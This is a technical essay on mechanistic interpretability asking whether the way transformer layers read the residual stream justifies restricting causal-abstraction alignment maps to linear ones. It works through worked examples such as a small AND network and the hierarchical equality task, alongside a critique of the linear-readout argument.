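# Does the way transformer layers read the residual stream justify linear alignment maps?

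## Causal abstraction and the problem of unrestricted alignment maps

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who has a network's weights already has every low-level causal fact about it, but in the form of vectors and matrices that no person can follow. An algorithm with a few named steps would be easier to follow, but it is hard to show that the network works that way, because many different procedures could produce the same outputs.

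To run the test, a researcher uses an alignment map to pair each intermediate variable of the algorithm with some part of the network's internal state, intervenes by changing that part, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Most published work admits only linear alignment maps, roughly those that rotate the state before dividing it up. Some limit on the maps is necessary, because without one almost any network passes the test for almost any algorithm. It is harder to establish whether the construction of transformers, the networks behind current language models, gives a reason to choose the linear limit in particular.

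### The transformer block

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of d numbers at each token position. This vector is the residual stream, written h. A lookup table supplies its starting value, and every later layer computes something from it and adds the result back. The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). In the GPT-2 design, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, take as their model, a block computes

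h′ = h + attn(LN(h))

h″ = h′ + mlp(LN(h′))

LN is layer normalization. It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts γ and β:

LN(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + β

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

Attention moves information between positions. Write u_t for the normalized stream at position t. Each attention head has three matrices, which turn u_t into a query, a key and a value, all of much lower dimension than the stream:

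q_t = W_Q u_t,  k_t = W_K u_t,  v_t = W_V u_t

The head scores each position s ≤ t by q_t · k_s / √d_k, where d_k is the dimension of a key. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights a_ts that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average Σ_s a_ts v_s. The layer concatenates the outputs of its heads, multiplies the result by a matrix W_O and adds the product to the residual stream.

The MLP layer treats each position separately:

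mlp(u) = W_out · act(W_in u + b_in) + b_out

Here act is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last block, the output layer computes the next-token probabilities as softmax(W_U LN(h)).

The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, describes attention and MLP layers as "reading" from the residual stream by a linear projection and "writing" to it by addition. In this vocabulary, a reader is any later component that takes the stream as input. Its input projection is the first matrix it applies to the normalized stream: W_Q, W_K and W_V for an attention head, W_in for an MLP layer, and W_U for the output layer. The Pythia models, discussed below, run attention and MLP layers in parallel, but each layer still begins by multiplying the normalized stream by a matrix.

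### Interchange interventions on a small network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain their method on a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs p and q, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = cos 20° · p − sin 20° · q

h₂ = sin 20° · p + cos 20° · q

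and it answers T when O = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive.

| Input (p, q) | h₁ | h₂ | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (F, F) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | F |
| (F, T) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | F |
| (T, F) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | F |
| (T, T) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | T |

The candidate algorithm copies p into a variable V₁ and q into a variable V₂, then outputs V₁ ∧ V₂. The algorithm is trivial, but whether the network represents p and q separately like this is a substantive question about its internal workings.

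An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. With (F, T) as the base and (T, T) as the source, we replace V₁ in the base run with its value from the source run. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes T, so the output becomes T. If we guess that neuron h₁ holds V₁, the same intervention on the network changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60. O is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs F, which disagrees with the algorithm.

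The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions on which they agree. There are 16 pairs of base and source here, and only the pair just described fails, so the IIA is 15/16, about 94%. That is less impressive than it looks, because a network that always answered F would score 12/16, or 75%.

The fault lies in the guess about h₁. Rotate the hidden state by 20° in the opposite direction:

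y₁ = cos 20° · h₁ + sin 20° · h₂

y₂ = −sin 20° · h₁ + cos 20° · h₂

Simplifying gives y₁ = p and y₂ = q. Swapping y₁ between the same two inputs and rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, so O = 0.08 and the network correctly outputs T. All 16 interventions now agree. Both variables were already in the network, each spread over two neurons.

In general, an alignment map φ is an invertible function that re-expresses a hidden state as z = φ(h). The researcher assigns some coordinates of z to each variable of the algorithm and leaves the rest unassigned. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats the unassigned part as a home for activity that makes no difference to behaviour. To intervene on a variable, one takes its coordinates from the source and all the others from the base, applies φ⁻¹ to get back an ordinary hidden state, and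 lets the network run on from there. If φ is a rotation and R_V contains the rows of its matrix that belong to the variable, the new state is

h* = h_base + R_Vᵀ R_V (h_source − h_base)

The intervention moves the base state toward the source state within one linear subspace and leaves every perpendicular direction alone.

### Searching for the map

In a real network, nobody knows the rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher picks a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable, and freezes the network and the algorithm. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output after each interchange intervention closer to the algorithm's. Finally, the researcher measures the IIA on a new set of interventions.

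Their main test used a hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is T when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They trained a three-layer ReLU network on this task and tested whether it computes the two equalities as intermediate values. In the best settings, DAS reached an IIA of 100% on the interventions it trained on. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%, and the best neuron-aligned version of the learned rotation reached 73%.

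The same paper includes a control with randomly initialised networks, which perform at chance. DAS with rotations could not raise the IIA on these networks when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. So rotations can also exploit random structure, but only when there is a great deal of it.

The definition in the DAS paper requires only that the alignment map be invertible, but the paper uses rotations and says it leaves nonlinear maps aside because they are harder to implement efficiently. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) still describe DAS as a search for an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that gives each variable a linear subspace.

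The habit also rests on a substantive assumption. A rotation can only isolate a variable that the network keeps in a linear subspace, and according to the linear representation hypothesis, networks do keep the variables they use as directions or linear subspaces of their activations. Sutter and colleagues place this hypothesis between a stricter one, in which variables line up with individual neurons, and a looser one, in which they may sit in any nonlinear arrangement.

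*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that definitions of the hypothesis have shifted across papers and are sometimes inconsistent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that tend to be conflated under that name. Variables are linearly represented when they enter the state as a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by its variable's value: h = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … . A variable is linearly readable when some weighted sum of the state's coordinates, w · h + c, recovers its value up to a small error. Variables can be linearly represented without all being linearly readable, because a state may hold more vectors f than it has coordinates, and the other terms can then distort any weighted sum meant to recover one variable. *Arithmetic in the Wild* also mentions schemes in which a feature is an angle on a circle or a magnitude rather than a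 direction.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter and colleagues took the general definition at its word and allowed every invertible map. They proved that, for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes the two agree under every interchange intervention. (The interventions may only insert values that some input really produces, possibly after earlier interventions. This is the kind of intervention that DAS uses.) In plain words, the assumptions are these:

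1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Text and digital images qualify.
2. No two inputs lead to the same hidden state at any layer. For transformers with random initial weights, the paper proves that this holds with probability 1, setting aside rounding.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some hidden state from which the rest of the network gives that answer outright, without a tie.
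4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm. It has a neuron for each variable, in layers that respect the order of the algorithm's steps, and each layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

The third assumption can fail in principle, because a language model's output layer may have too few dimensions for every token to be able to get the highest score, though this seems to be rare in practice. None of the five assumptions is about how the network arrives at its answers.

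The AND network meets all of them, so it can serve as a simple example of the idea behind the proof. A different algorithm for AND first computes E, which is true when p and q are equal, and then outputs E ∧ p. Nothing in the network's arithmetic compares p with q, but an alignment map still exists that gives this algorithm an IIA of 100%.

We can number the four inputs 1 to 4 and choose φ to send their hidden states to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. We assign the first coordinate to E and leave the second unassigned. Swapping the first coordinate produces a point (m, n), where m is the number of the source and n the number of the base. If m and n are equal, nothing has changed and the network gives its usual correct answer. If they differ, no input produces that point, so we can still choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. Since m fixes E and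 n fixes p, the point determines the algorithm's answer. We let φ⁻¹ send the point to an unused hidden state with O above zero if that answer is T, and to one with O below zero if it is F. There are enough hidden states to do this, because only twelve points have m ≠ n and there are infinitely many hidden states on each side of the line O = 0. φ can pair the remaining points and hidden states one-to-one in any way.

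The full proof does this layer by layer for countably many inputs. These inputs produce only countably many hidden states and swaps, while the real numbers are uncountable, so φ can give every state its own value in every coordinate. Networks are continuous, so any state that yields an answer outright is surrounded by a small ball of states that yield the same answer, which leaves uncountably many unused states to map the swapped points to. The spare coordinate in each layer carries the values of earlier variables forward.

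In effect, the map computes the algorithm's answer itself and then looks up a hidden state that makes the network output it. The network contributes little more than a set of hidden states that produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues themselves call this a form of extreme overfitting.

No linear map can align this algorithm with the AND network. Take the base (T, T), where O = 0.08. The source (T, F) has E false, so the swap must lower O to zero or below, a drop of at least 0.08. The same holds for the source (F, T). Under a linear map, the drop from the source (F, F) is the sum of those two, so O ends up at −0.08 or lower and the network outputs F. The algorithm requires T, because E and p are both true. In this case at least, restricting the maps to linear ones rules out an algorithm that unrestricted maps allow.

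### Random networks that pass the test

An existence proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a map, or that the map would work on inputs outside its training data. Sutter and colleagues tested this by repeating the DAS experiments with three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a greedy search looks for the best ones to assign to each variable. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in ordinary DAS. The nonlinear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network whose steps can each be undone exactly. Adding layers or widening them makes it more powerful.

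The first task was hierarchical equality again, with four objects of four numbers each. The MLP had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Each alignment map was trained on 1,280,000 interventions and tested on 10,000 new ones. For the algorithm that computes both equalities, the most powerful RevNet reached over 80% IIA at the first layer of a randomly initialised MLP that had no training and could not do the task.

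The theorem does not cover that case, since a random network breaks the fifth assumption. A network that fails at a task can still match an algorithm that solves it because every test run here includes a swap, and after a swap the map determines which state the network continues from. On ordinary runs, which have no swap, an invertible map changes nothing, so the network still makes its own mistakes.

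One clear failure shows that "any algorithm" is too strong in practice. A third algorithm, which stores the first object and does all the computation in the final step, stayed near 50% under all three kinds of map, even on the trained network. The RevNet could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training interventions with over 99% accuracy, but it got no higher than 55% on the full training set. The likely explanation is that the map the theorem describes exists, but a RevNet of this size lacks the capacity to express it.

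The most telling experiment seems to be one in which the correct algorithm was known. The task was to evaluate (a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c), where a, b and c each state whether two objects are equal. One algorithm computes a ∧ b and b ∧ c and joins them with OR. The other computes b and a ∨ c and joins them with AND. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to hold the first algorithm's two variables in its second layer. With orthogonal maps, the first algorithm had a perfect IIA and the second about 75%. They then trained a network on the second algorithm. With orthogonal maps, the second algorithm now scored higher, and the first scored about 65%. With RevNets as the maps, the gap between the two algorithms' scores almost vanished for the first network and disappeared for the second.

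They also tested language models from the Pythia suite, at four sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification. A prompt introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it picks the name accordingly. They intervened at the model's middle layer and assigned half of the hidden dimensions to the variable.

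With RevNets, the IIA was close to 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, at least when training and test sentences drew on the same names. The algorithm could also be fitted to the two smallest models, which never learn the task, though somewhat less accurately once they were fully trained. In a repeat with five other seeds of the largest model, the search failed on one, which the paper attributes to poor training of the map.

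### The need for a reason to prefer linear maps

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A test that allows only linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly, but passing a test that allows any map means almost nothing. Maps of increasing power fall between these extremes, and there is no agreement on how powerful a map the test should allow.

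Interpretability researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some variable from a network's hidden states. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the variable on its own instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed control tasks, measures of a probe's complexity and several other remedies, but never settled on one. For alignment maps, the paper that proves the theorem treats its results as intuitive support for the linear hypothesis, but says it cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. It recommends deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the variable is linearly encoded.

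*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines abstraction relative to a class 𝒱 of permitted alignment maps, so an algorithm matches a network only with respect to 𝒱. It helps to make this choice explicit, but the test itself cannot determine which 𝒱 to use. Linear maps distinguished the planted algorithm from its rival, which is some evidence for them. But that result comes from two small networks trained to hold the variables in separate neurons, which is about the easiest case for a linear map. A general defence of linear maps has to be based on how networks store or use information.

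One possible reason to require linear alignment maps is linear readout. Attention and MLP layers begin by multiplying the normalized residual stream by a matrix. According to this argument, later layers can use only what is linearly accessible in the stream, so a map that extracts anything more finds variables the network could not use.

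## The argument from linear readout and what its premises establish

### Origins in neuroscience and image classifiers

Neuroscientists relied on linear readout before interpretability researchers did. To learn what a brain area represents, they record its activity while a person or animal looks at different stimuli, then train a classifier to distinguish the stimuli using only the recordings. The classifier is usually linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the recorded signals with a threshold. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* gives the usual reason for this choice, which is that a linear classifier is a simple model of a neuron that receives signals from the area. The weights are analogous to the strengths of synapses, and the threshold to the level at which the neuron fires.

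Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, reconstruct the reasoning behind linear decoding. On this reasoning, the retina's output already contains all the visual information that the brain can act on, and later areas can only make its format more usable. Researchers came to use linear decoding as the test of a usable format. The paper cites Misaki and colleagues, who call linearly decodable information "explicit" because a single unit could read it out "in a single step". Researchers avoided nonlinear classifiers because these might extract information that the brain itself could not use. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues raises much the same worry about unrestricted alignment maps.

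All of this depends on how neurons combine their inputs. *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics* says that if the brain tells patterns apart by linear combinations, then linear classifiers mirror what it does. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, doubt that this condition holds, since real neurons probably read from few inputs and in nonlinear ways. Some recordings also pool signals from the whole brain, which no single area receives, so only the experimenter reads the pooled signals. A linear classifier can also pick up patterns that no neuron uses. In brain scans of the primary visual cortex, it can detect the orientation of a grating from coarse biases in how the area maps the visual field, which are separate from the columns of cells that respond to orientation.

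A transformer removes some of these doubts, because researchers know exactly which components read the residual stream and with which weights. But the first well-known use of linear readout in deep learning came before transformers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier on each layer of an image-recognition network to predict the image's label. They start from the fact that no layer can add information about the input, so a deeper layer can only improve the format of that information. As an example, they note that printing a photograph of a lion as hexadecimal digits preserves at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from the digits. In ResNet-50, a network with sixteen residual blocks, the probe's error fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block to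 31% after the last.

Alain and Bengio used linear probes because the last layer of a classifier is linear, so training pushes the features that enter it to be linearly separable. They say that any linear separability in earlier layers is only a by-product. Sutter and colleagues trace the linear representation hypothesis back to Alain and Bengio's paper, but it gives no reason why a middle layer would have to store anything linearly.

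In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue for linear representation from how layers read their input. They describe a typical layer as a linear function followed by a nonlinearity. If the previous layer represents a feature linearly, a neuron in the next layer can select it, so that the feature consistently excites or inhibits that neuron. If the feature were represented nonlinearly, the network could not do this "in a single step". They call linearly represented features "linearly accessible". They concede that a network can build nonlinear representations and retrieve information from them over several layers, but their intuition is that this is generally inefficient.

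### The argument in numbered steps

For alignment maps, these ideas combine into the following argument:

1. Every component that reads the residual stream begins by multiplying the normalized stream, x, by a matrix W.
2. The component can therefore respond to x only through Wx, which is a list of weighted sums of x's coordinates.
3. So the component can use a variable only if the variable is linearly readable.
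4. An alignment map should find only variables that later components can use.
5. Linear alignment maps find exactly the variables that are linearly readable.
6. Therefore, alignment maps should be linear.

The first two steps are true of the transformers described above. The fourth is a reasonable judgement about what the test is for, given that unrestricted maps found algorithms in random networks. The argument fails at the third and fifth steps. A component that takes weighted sums as inputs can still compute something nonlinear from them, and a linear alignment map is not the same as a linear readout.

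### What a linear first step proves

Write the reader as R(x) = g(Wx), where g stands for everything it does after the matrix. Suppose a vector n lies in the null space of W, so that Wn = 0. Then

R(x + n) = g(Wx + Wn) = g(Wx) = R(x)

and adding n to the stream makes no difference to this reader. Any x splits into a part in the row space of W and a perpendicular part in the null space, x = x_row + x_null, so R(x) = R(x_row). The map from x to x_row is a linear projection. The first two steps therefore prove that the reader's output depends only on a linear projection of x.

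The premises put no restriction on g. For example, the function |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) first applies a matrix whose rows pick out x₁ and −x₁, and it depends only on the first coordinate of x, but it is not a linear function of x.

How much the projection removes depends on the shape of the matrix, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for each standard component. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, each head's queries, keys and values have 64, and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. A matrix cannot respond to more dimensions than it has rows, so the counts are as follows:

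| Reader | Rows × columns | Dimensions it responds to (at most) | Dimensions it ignores (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head's value matrix | 64 × 768 | 64 | 704 |
| One head's query, key and value matrices together | 192 × 768 | 192 | 576 |
| All 12 heads of an attention layer | 2,304 × 768 | 768 | 0 |
| An MLP layer | 3,072 × 768 | 768 | 0 |

For a single head this is a substantial result. Whatever the head takes from a position's vector, it takes from a subspace with at most a quarter of the stream's dimensions. (Most directions lie partly inside that subspace, so the head does not ignore them entirely, but it responds only to the part inside.)

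For an MLP layer the result may be empty. If the columns of W are linearly independent, which 3,072 rows easily allow, then Wx determines x completely:

x = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(Wx)

Suppose a component first multiplies the stream x by a matrix W, and x can be recovered from Wx. Any function f(x) can then be written as g(Wx), where g recovers x and applies f. So knowing that a component begins with a matrix does not rule out any function of the stream. A real MLP layer cannot compute every g, but its limits come from its activation function and number of neurons.

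The same is true of the rest of the network as a whole. It reads every direction that at least one later component reads, so a single later MLP layer with a full-rank input matrix is enough for it to read them all.

Even a reading matrix with a large null space does not exclude the problematic nonlinear maps. The output of the small AND network depends only on h₁ + h₂, so moving the hidden state along (1, −1) does not change it. The nonlinear map φ that fitted the algorithm E ∧ p to this network still works, because after each swap it produces a hidden state whose sum h₁ + h₂ falls on the required side of 1.8. The matrix limits which changes to the hidden state affect the output, but not how φ constructs that state. To exclude the map, we have to require separately that the variable be linearly readable. E does not meet this requirement, because no straight line separates the hidden states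 for (F, F) and (T, T) from the other two.

### One neuron and one layer

The claim about a single step is correct for one neuron. Before its activation function, a neuron computes a = w · x + b. Suppose this number tracks a variable v, so that a = αv + β on every input, with α not zero. Then

v = (w · x + b − β)/α

which is a weighted sum of x's coordinates plus a constant. So v is linearly readable, and conversely, a neuron can track any linearly readable variable by using the right weights.

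An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, however, and adds up their outputs. An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows the difference. They describe a circuit for the hierarchical equality task that stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but never whether the second pair matches. We can turn it into a two-dimensional state by writing +1 for true and −1 for false. Let e₁ be whether the first pair matches and e₂ whether the second does. The answer is then e₁e₂, and the state is

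x = (e₁, e₁e₂)

The first pair's value, e₁, is simply the first coordinate. The second pair's value is not linearly readable. It is +1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A weighted sum w · x + c averages c over the first two states and also over the last two, so it cannot be high on one pair and low on the other. Yet

e₂ = ½(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)

holds at all four states. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so an MLP layer can compute e₂ with four neurons and add it to the stream, where any later component can read it linearly. No single neuron selected e₂, but the layer recovered it in one pass. "A single step" therefore means something different for a neuron than for a layer, and the readers in the argument are layers.

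### Subspaces, linear readability and linear interventions

Discussions of linearity often treat three conclusions as one: that variables occupy linear subspaces, that they are linearly readable, and that interventions on them should be linear. Barez and colleagues' survey includes all three in its definition of the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction, adding that direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly, and projecting the state onto it approximately measures the concept's strength.

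The null-space result supports only a weak form of the claim about subspaces, which is that everything a reader uses lies in the row space of its input projection. It doesn't show how the variables divide that space. In the example above, e₁ takes up one coordinate while e₂ depends on both, so the two variables have no separate subspaces. When the row space is the whole stream, the weak form is trivially true.

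Linear readability is a stronger property, and the premises establish it only for what one neuron can track. Even a perfect linear readout of one variable is compatible with an arbitrarily nonlinear code in the rest of the state. *Three types of remapping with linear decoders*, a paper on how the hippocampus represents the environment, derives the most general code that a linear decoder D can read. In that code, the activity can contain any nonlinear term in the null space of D, in addition to the part that carries the decoded variable.

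A linear intervention does not require linear readability. A linear alignment map assigns a variable to a subspace, and the variable's value can be any function of the position within it. If e₂ were the algorithm's only variable, we could assign both coordinates to it. Every swap would then carry over the source's value of e₂ correctly, although no weighted sum of the coordinates recovers it. Large subspaces leave ample room for such nonlinear encodings. In the experiments on Pythia models, Sutter and colleagues assigned half of the hidden dimensions to a single two-valued variable.

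Nor is linear readability enough. Suppose the algorithm has both variables and we want to change e₁ from +1 to −1 while keeping e₂. Consider two interventions:

| Base (e₁, e₂) | Base state | Source (e₁, e₂) | Source state | Required state | Required change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−2, −2) |
| (+1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, +2) |

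In both rows, the source state minus the base state is (−2, 0). A linear alignment map computes the change from that difference alone, so it adds the same vector in both cases, and at least one result is wrong. Aiming for a different state that the four neurons would read correctly does not help, because once x₁ is negative, they give +1 only if x₂ is negative and −1 only if x₂ is positive. The map would have to add the same amount b to x₂ in both rows and make 1 + b negative and −1 + b positive, which is impossible. So e₁ is linearly readable, but no linear intervention can change it while leaving e₂ unchanged.

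The fifth step of the argument therefore fails, because linear maps can capture variables that are not linearly readable and can miss some that are. A researcher who wants to admit only linearly readable variables has to add that as a separate condition, for example by requiring that a weighted sum recover the variable's value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard themselves treat linear readout as a heuristic. Like *Parasite Features*, they define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. A nonlinear map makes their circuit fit the usual algorithm for hierarchical equality, but they leave open whether the circuit should count as implementing it. The answer seems to depend on what we want the explanation to do, since the circuit has all the information about the second pair but never uses that information as a separate quantity.

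### Hewitt's objection

John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, rejects the appeal to architecture altogether. He asks what the residual stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. The stream at a late layer is a plain sum of everything added before, but that does not make the effect of an intervention predictable. If we add a vector v after layer q, the stream at a later layer ℓ changes by

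v + Δ_{q+1} + … + Δ_ℓ

where each Δ is the change in one later layer's output. These changes depend on v through MLPs and normalization, and on the other tokens through attention. In general they are not zero, and they are not a simple function of v.

He also points out that networks without residual connections have the same kind of linearity. The state at a given layer is a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. If such a sum made a network linear in some useful sense, every feed-forward network would be linear in that sense.

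His objection about how layers read the stream agrees with the derivation above that starting with a linear transformation does not make a function any more linear. He grants that directions outside the span of W₂ cannot affect an MLP's output, but says that this is vacuous when the matrix has rank d, the full dimension of the stream. In his notation, W₂ is the output matrix, which limits what the layer can write. He presumably meant the input matrix W₁, for which the statement is correct.

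Part of his case against linear writing depends on where the model applies normalization. He describes an MLP whose output is normalized, and concludes that its contribution is not linear even in the activations of its own neurons. GPT-2 instead normalizes the layer's input, so its MLP output is a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by one neuron's activation. But this concerns how the layer writes to the residual stream, and it does not support the claim about how layers read from it.

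Hewitt says that his post is not about the linear representation hypothesis, and he grants that additive interventions often work and that residual connections probably make it easier to learn functions for which such interventions work. He also accepts that predictions are log-linear in the final state, the one place where Alain and Bengio's original argument applies. He advises judging methods such as steering vectors (vectors that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour) by their results, without citing the architecture as support. His objection to the numbered argument seems right, but it leaves open whether training favours linear codes even though the architecture permits others.

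### Why training might still favour linear codes

One reason to expect linear codes is that they take little computation to read. Any neuron or attention head can include a linearly readable variable in its weighted sums without extra computation. In the example above, reading e₂ took four neurons, and only later layers could use it as a linear input. If many components use the same variable, training should favor making it linearly readable early. Elhage and colleagues add that layers naturally produce linear codes, since a neuron that matches a pattern fires more strongly the better the match. They also suggest that directions may help a network generalize to inputs unlike those it has seen. These are arguments about efficiency, and a network may still use a code that takes more computation to read when only one layer uses the variable.

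Another argument starts from interference. In superposition, where a state holds more features than dimensions and their directions are only nearly perpendicular, each active feature looks like slight activity in the others. Suppose this adds a small error ε to the state. A linear readout is off by w · ε, whatever the value of the variable. With a nonlinear readout, the error can depend on the state. If a reader multiplies two coordinates, it gets

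(x₁ + ε₁)(x₂ + ε₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁ε₂ + x₂ε₁ + ε₁ε₂

so large coordinates amplify the noise. When many unrelated features are active at once, a readout whose error does not grow with them is easier to rely on.

I would not put much weight on this as a defence of linear reading, however.

Some nonlinear readouts don't amplify noise. If each coordinate is off by at most ε, the four-neuron formula for e₂ is also off by at most ε. Nonlinearity can also remove interference that a linear readout leaves in. In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, a network stores five features in two dimensions, arranged as a regular pentagon when the features are rarely active. If only one feature is active, with value 1, projecting onto the other four directions gives false readings of 0.31 for the two neighbours and −0.81 for the two opposite. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 sets all four to zero and leaves 0.69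 for the active feature. So superposition combines linear storage with nonlinear filtering, and there are limits to how many features a purely linear readout can recover.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, writes that the paper's definition of linear representation conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second claim much deeper and divides it into two parts. "Composition as Addition" means that features combine by adding their vectors. "Intensity as Scaling" means that a stronger instance of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Under this definition, a feature may have several dimensions, as long as each of its possible values forms a ray from a common zero point.

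Olah mentions a possible third criterion, that features be "almost linearly readable", meaning that a linear function recovers a feature's intensity up to some noise. He is not sure how to formalize it or whether it belongs in the definition. For well-separated one-dimensional features, this criterion follows from the other two. For a feature whose values form a continuous curve or surface, it may not follow, because neighbouring values have nearly parallel vectors and are hard to tell apart.

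Of these properties, composition as addition does the most for linear alignment maps. Suppose the state is a sum of separate contributions, one for each variable:

x = F₁(v₁) + F₂(v₂) + …

To change v₁ to v₁′, we add F₁(v₁′) − F₁(v₁), whatever the other variables are. If the contributions also lie in linearly independent subspaces, a linear map can isolate each of them exactly, and if the subspaces are perpendicular, a rotation can. The functions F may be nonlinear, so the variables need not be linearly readable. This additivity failed in the hierarchical equality example, where the change required for e₁ depended on e₂.

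Additivity depends on how earlier layers write variables into the stream, and the matrix at the start of a later layer does not guarantee it. Sutter and colleagues note that there is no a priori reason to expect a network that computes nonlinear functions to encode information linearly. Barez and colleagues review evidence for and against the linear representation hypothesis and conclude that it is best seen as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

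## What attention and the output layer can read

An input projection puts almost no limit on what a component can compute, so the readout argument depends on what the component does after the projection. The argument is strongest for attention heads and the output layer, because much of their later computation is also linear.

### The value-output path

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analyse where a head attends separately from what it copies, and multiply the value and output matrices into a single matrix, W_OV. The head then adds

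o_t = Σ_s a_ts W_OV u_s

to the stream at position t. With the weights a_ts fixed, this is a linear function of the normalized states u_s.

Because this path is linear, adding a vector δ to u_s changes o_t by a_ts W_OV δ, whatever u_s was before. The path also cannot make a variable linearly readable unless it already was, because any weighted sum of the output is a weighted sum of the input: w · (W_OV u_s) = (W_OVᵀ w) · u_s.

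Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer attention-only models make errors that follow from this structure. The later token that attends to an earlier one affects the earlier token's contribution to the prediction only through the attention weight. If one head learns to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

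However, a head can carry a variable it cannot decode. In the hierarchical equality example, e₂ is not linearly readable from the state x = (e₁, e₁e₂). But a head can copy both coordinates to another position, where four neurons of an MLP layer can compute e₂. So e₂ can affect the output even when the first component to read the state reads it only linearly. An alignment map that ignored e₂ at the original position would miss a variable the network uses.

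Averaging is a better reason for the network to use linear codes. Suppose a head gives equal weight to two positions with the same e₂. If their states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), e₂ is +1 at both, and the average state is (0, 0). If their states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), e₂ is −1 at both, but the average is again (0, 0), so e₂ can't be recovered from it. When a variable is linearly readable, the weighted sum that reads it at each position also gives its average value when applied to the average state. A network that pools a variable over many positions therefore benefits from making it linearly readable first, though this benefit doesn't arise for a head that attends to one position at a time.

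### The query-key score

The score that decides where a head attends is

q_t · k_s / √d_k = u_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K u_s / √d_k

The attention score is bilinear, meaning linear in either state when the other is fixed. For a given query, the head applies a linear readout to every earlier state. But the readout's weights, W_Kᵀ W_Q u_t / √d_k, depend on the query, so different positions read the same state differently.

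Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use bilinearity to explain individual attention scores. They write each state as a sum of feature vectors, so the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". Features for the names of aunts and uncles, active on the first "Sally", help direct the attention of the responsible heads to that token. When the researchers removed those features from the keys of a selected set of heads, roughly 3–10% of the total, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names. These features are directions in the stream, and they affected the output through the keys alone, so this is a good example of the kind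 of reading the argument describes.

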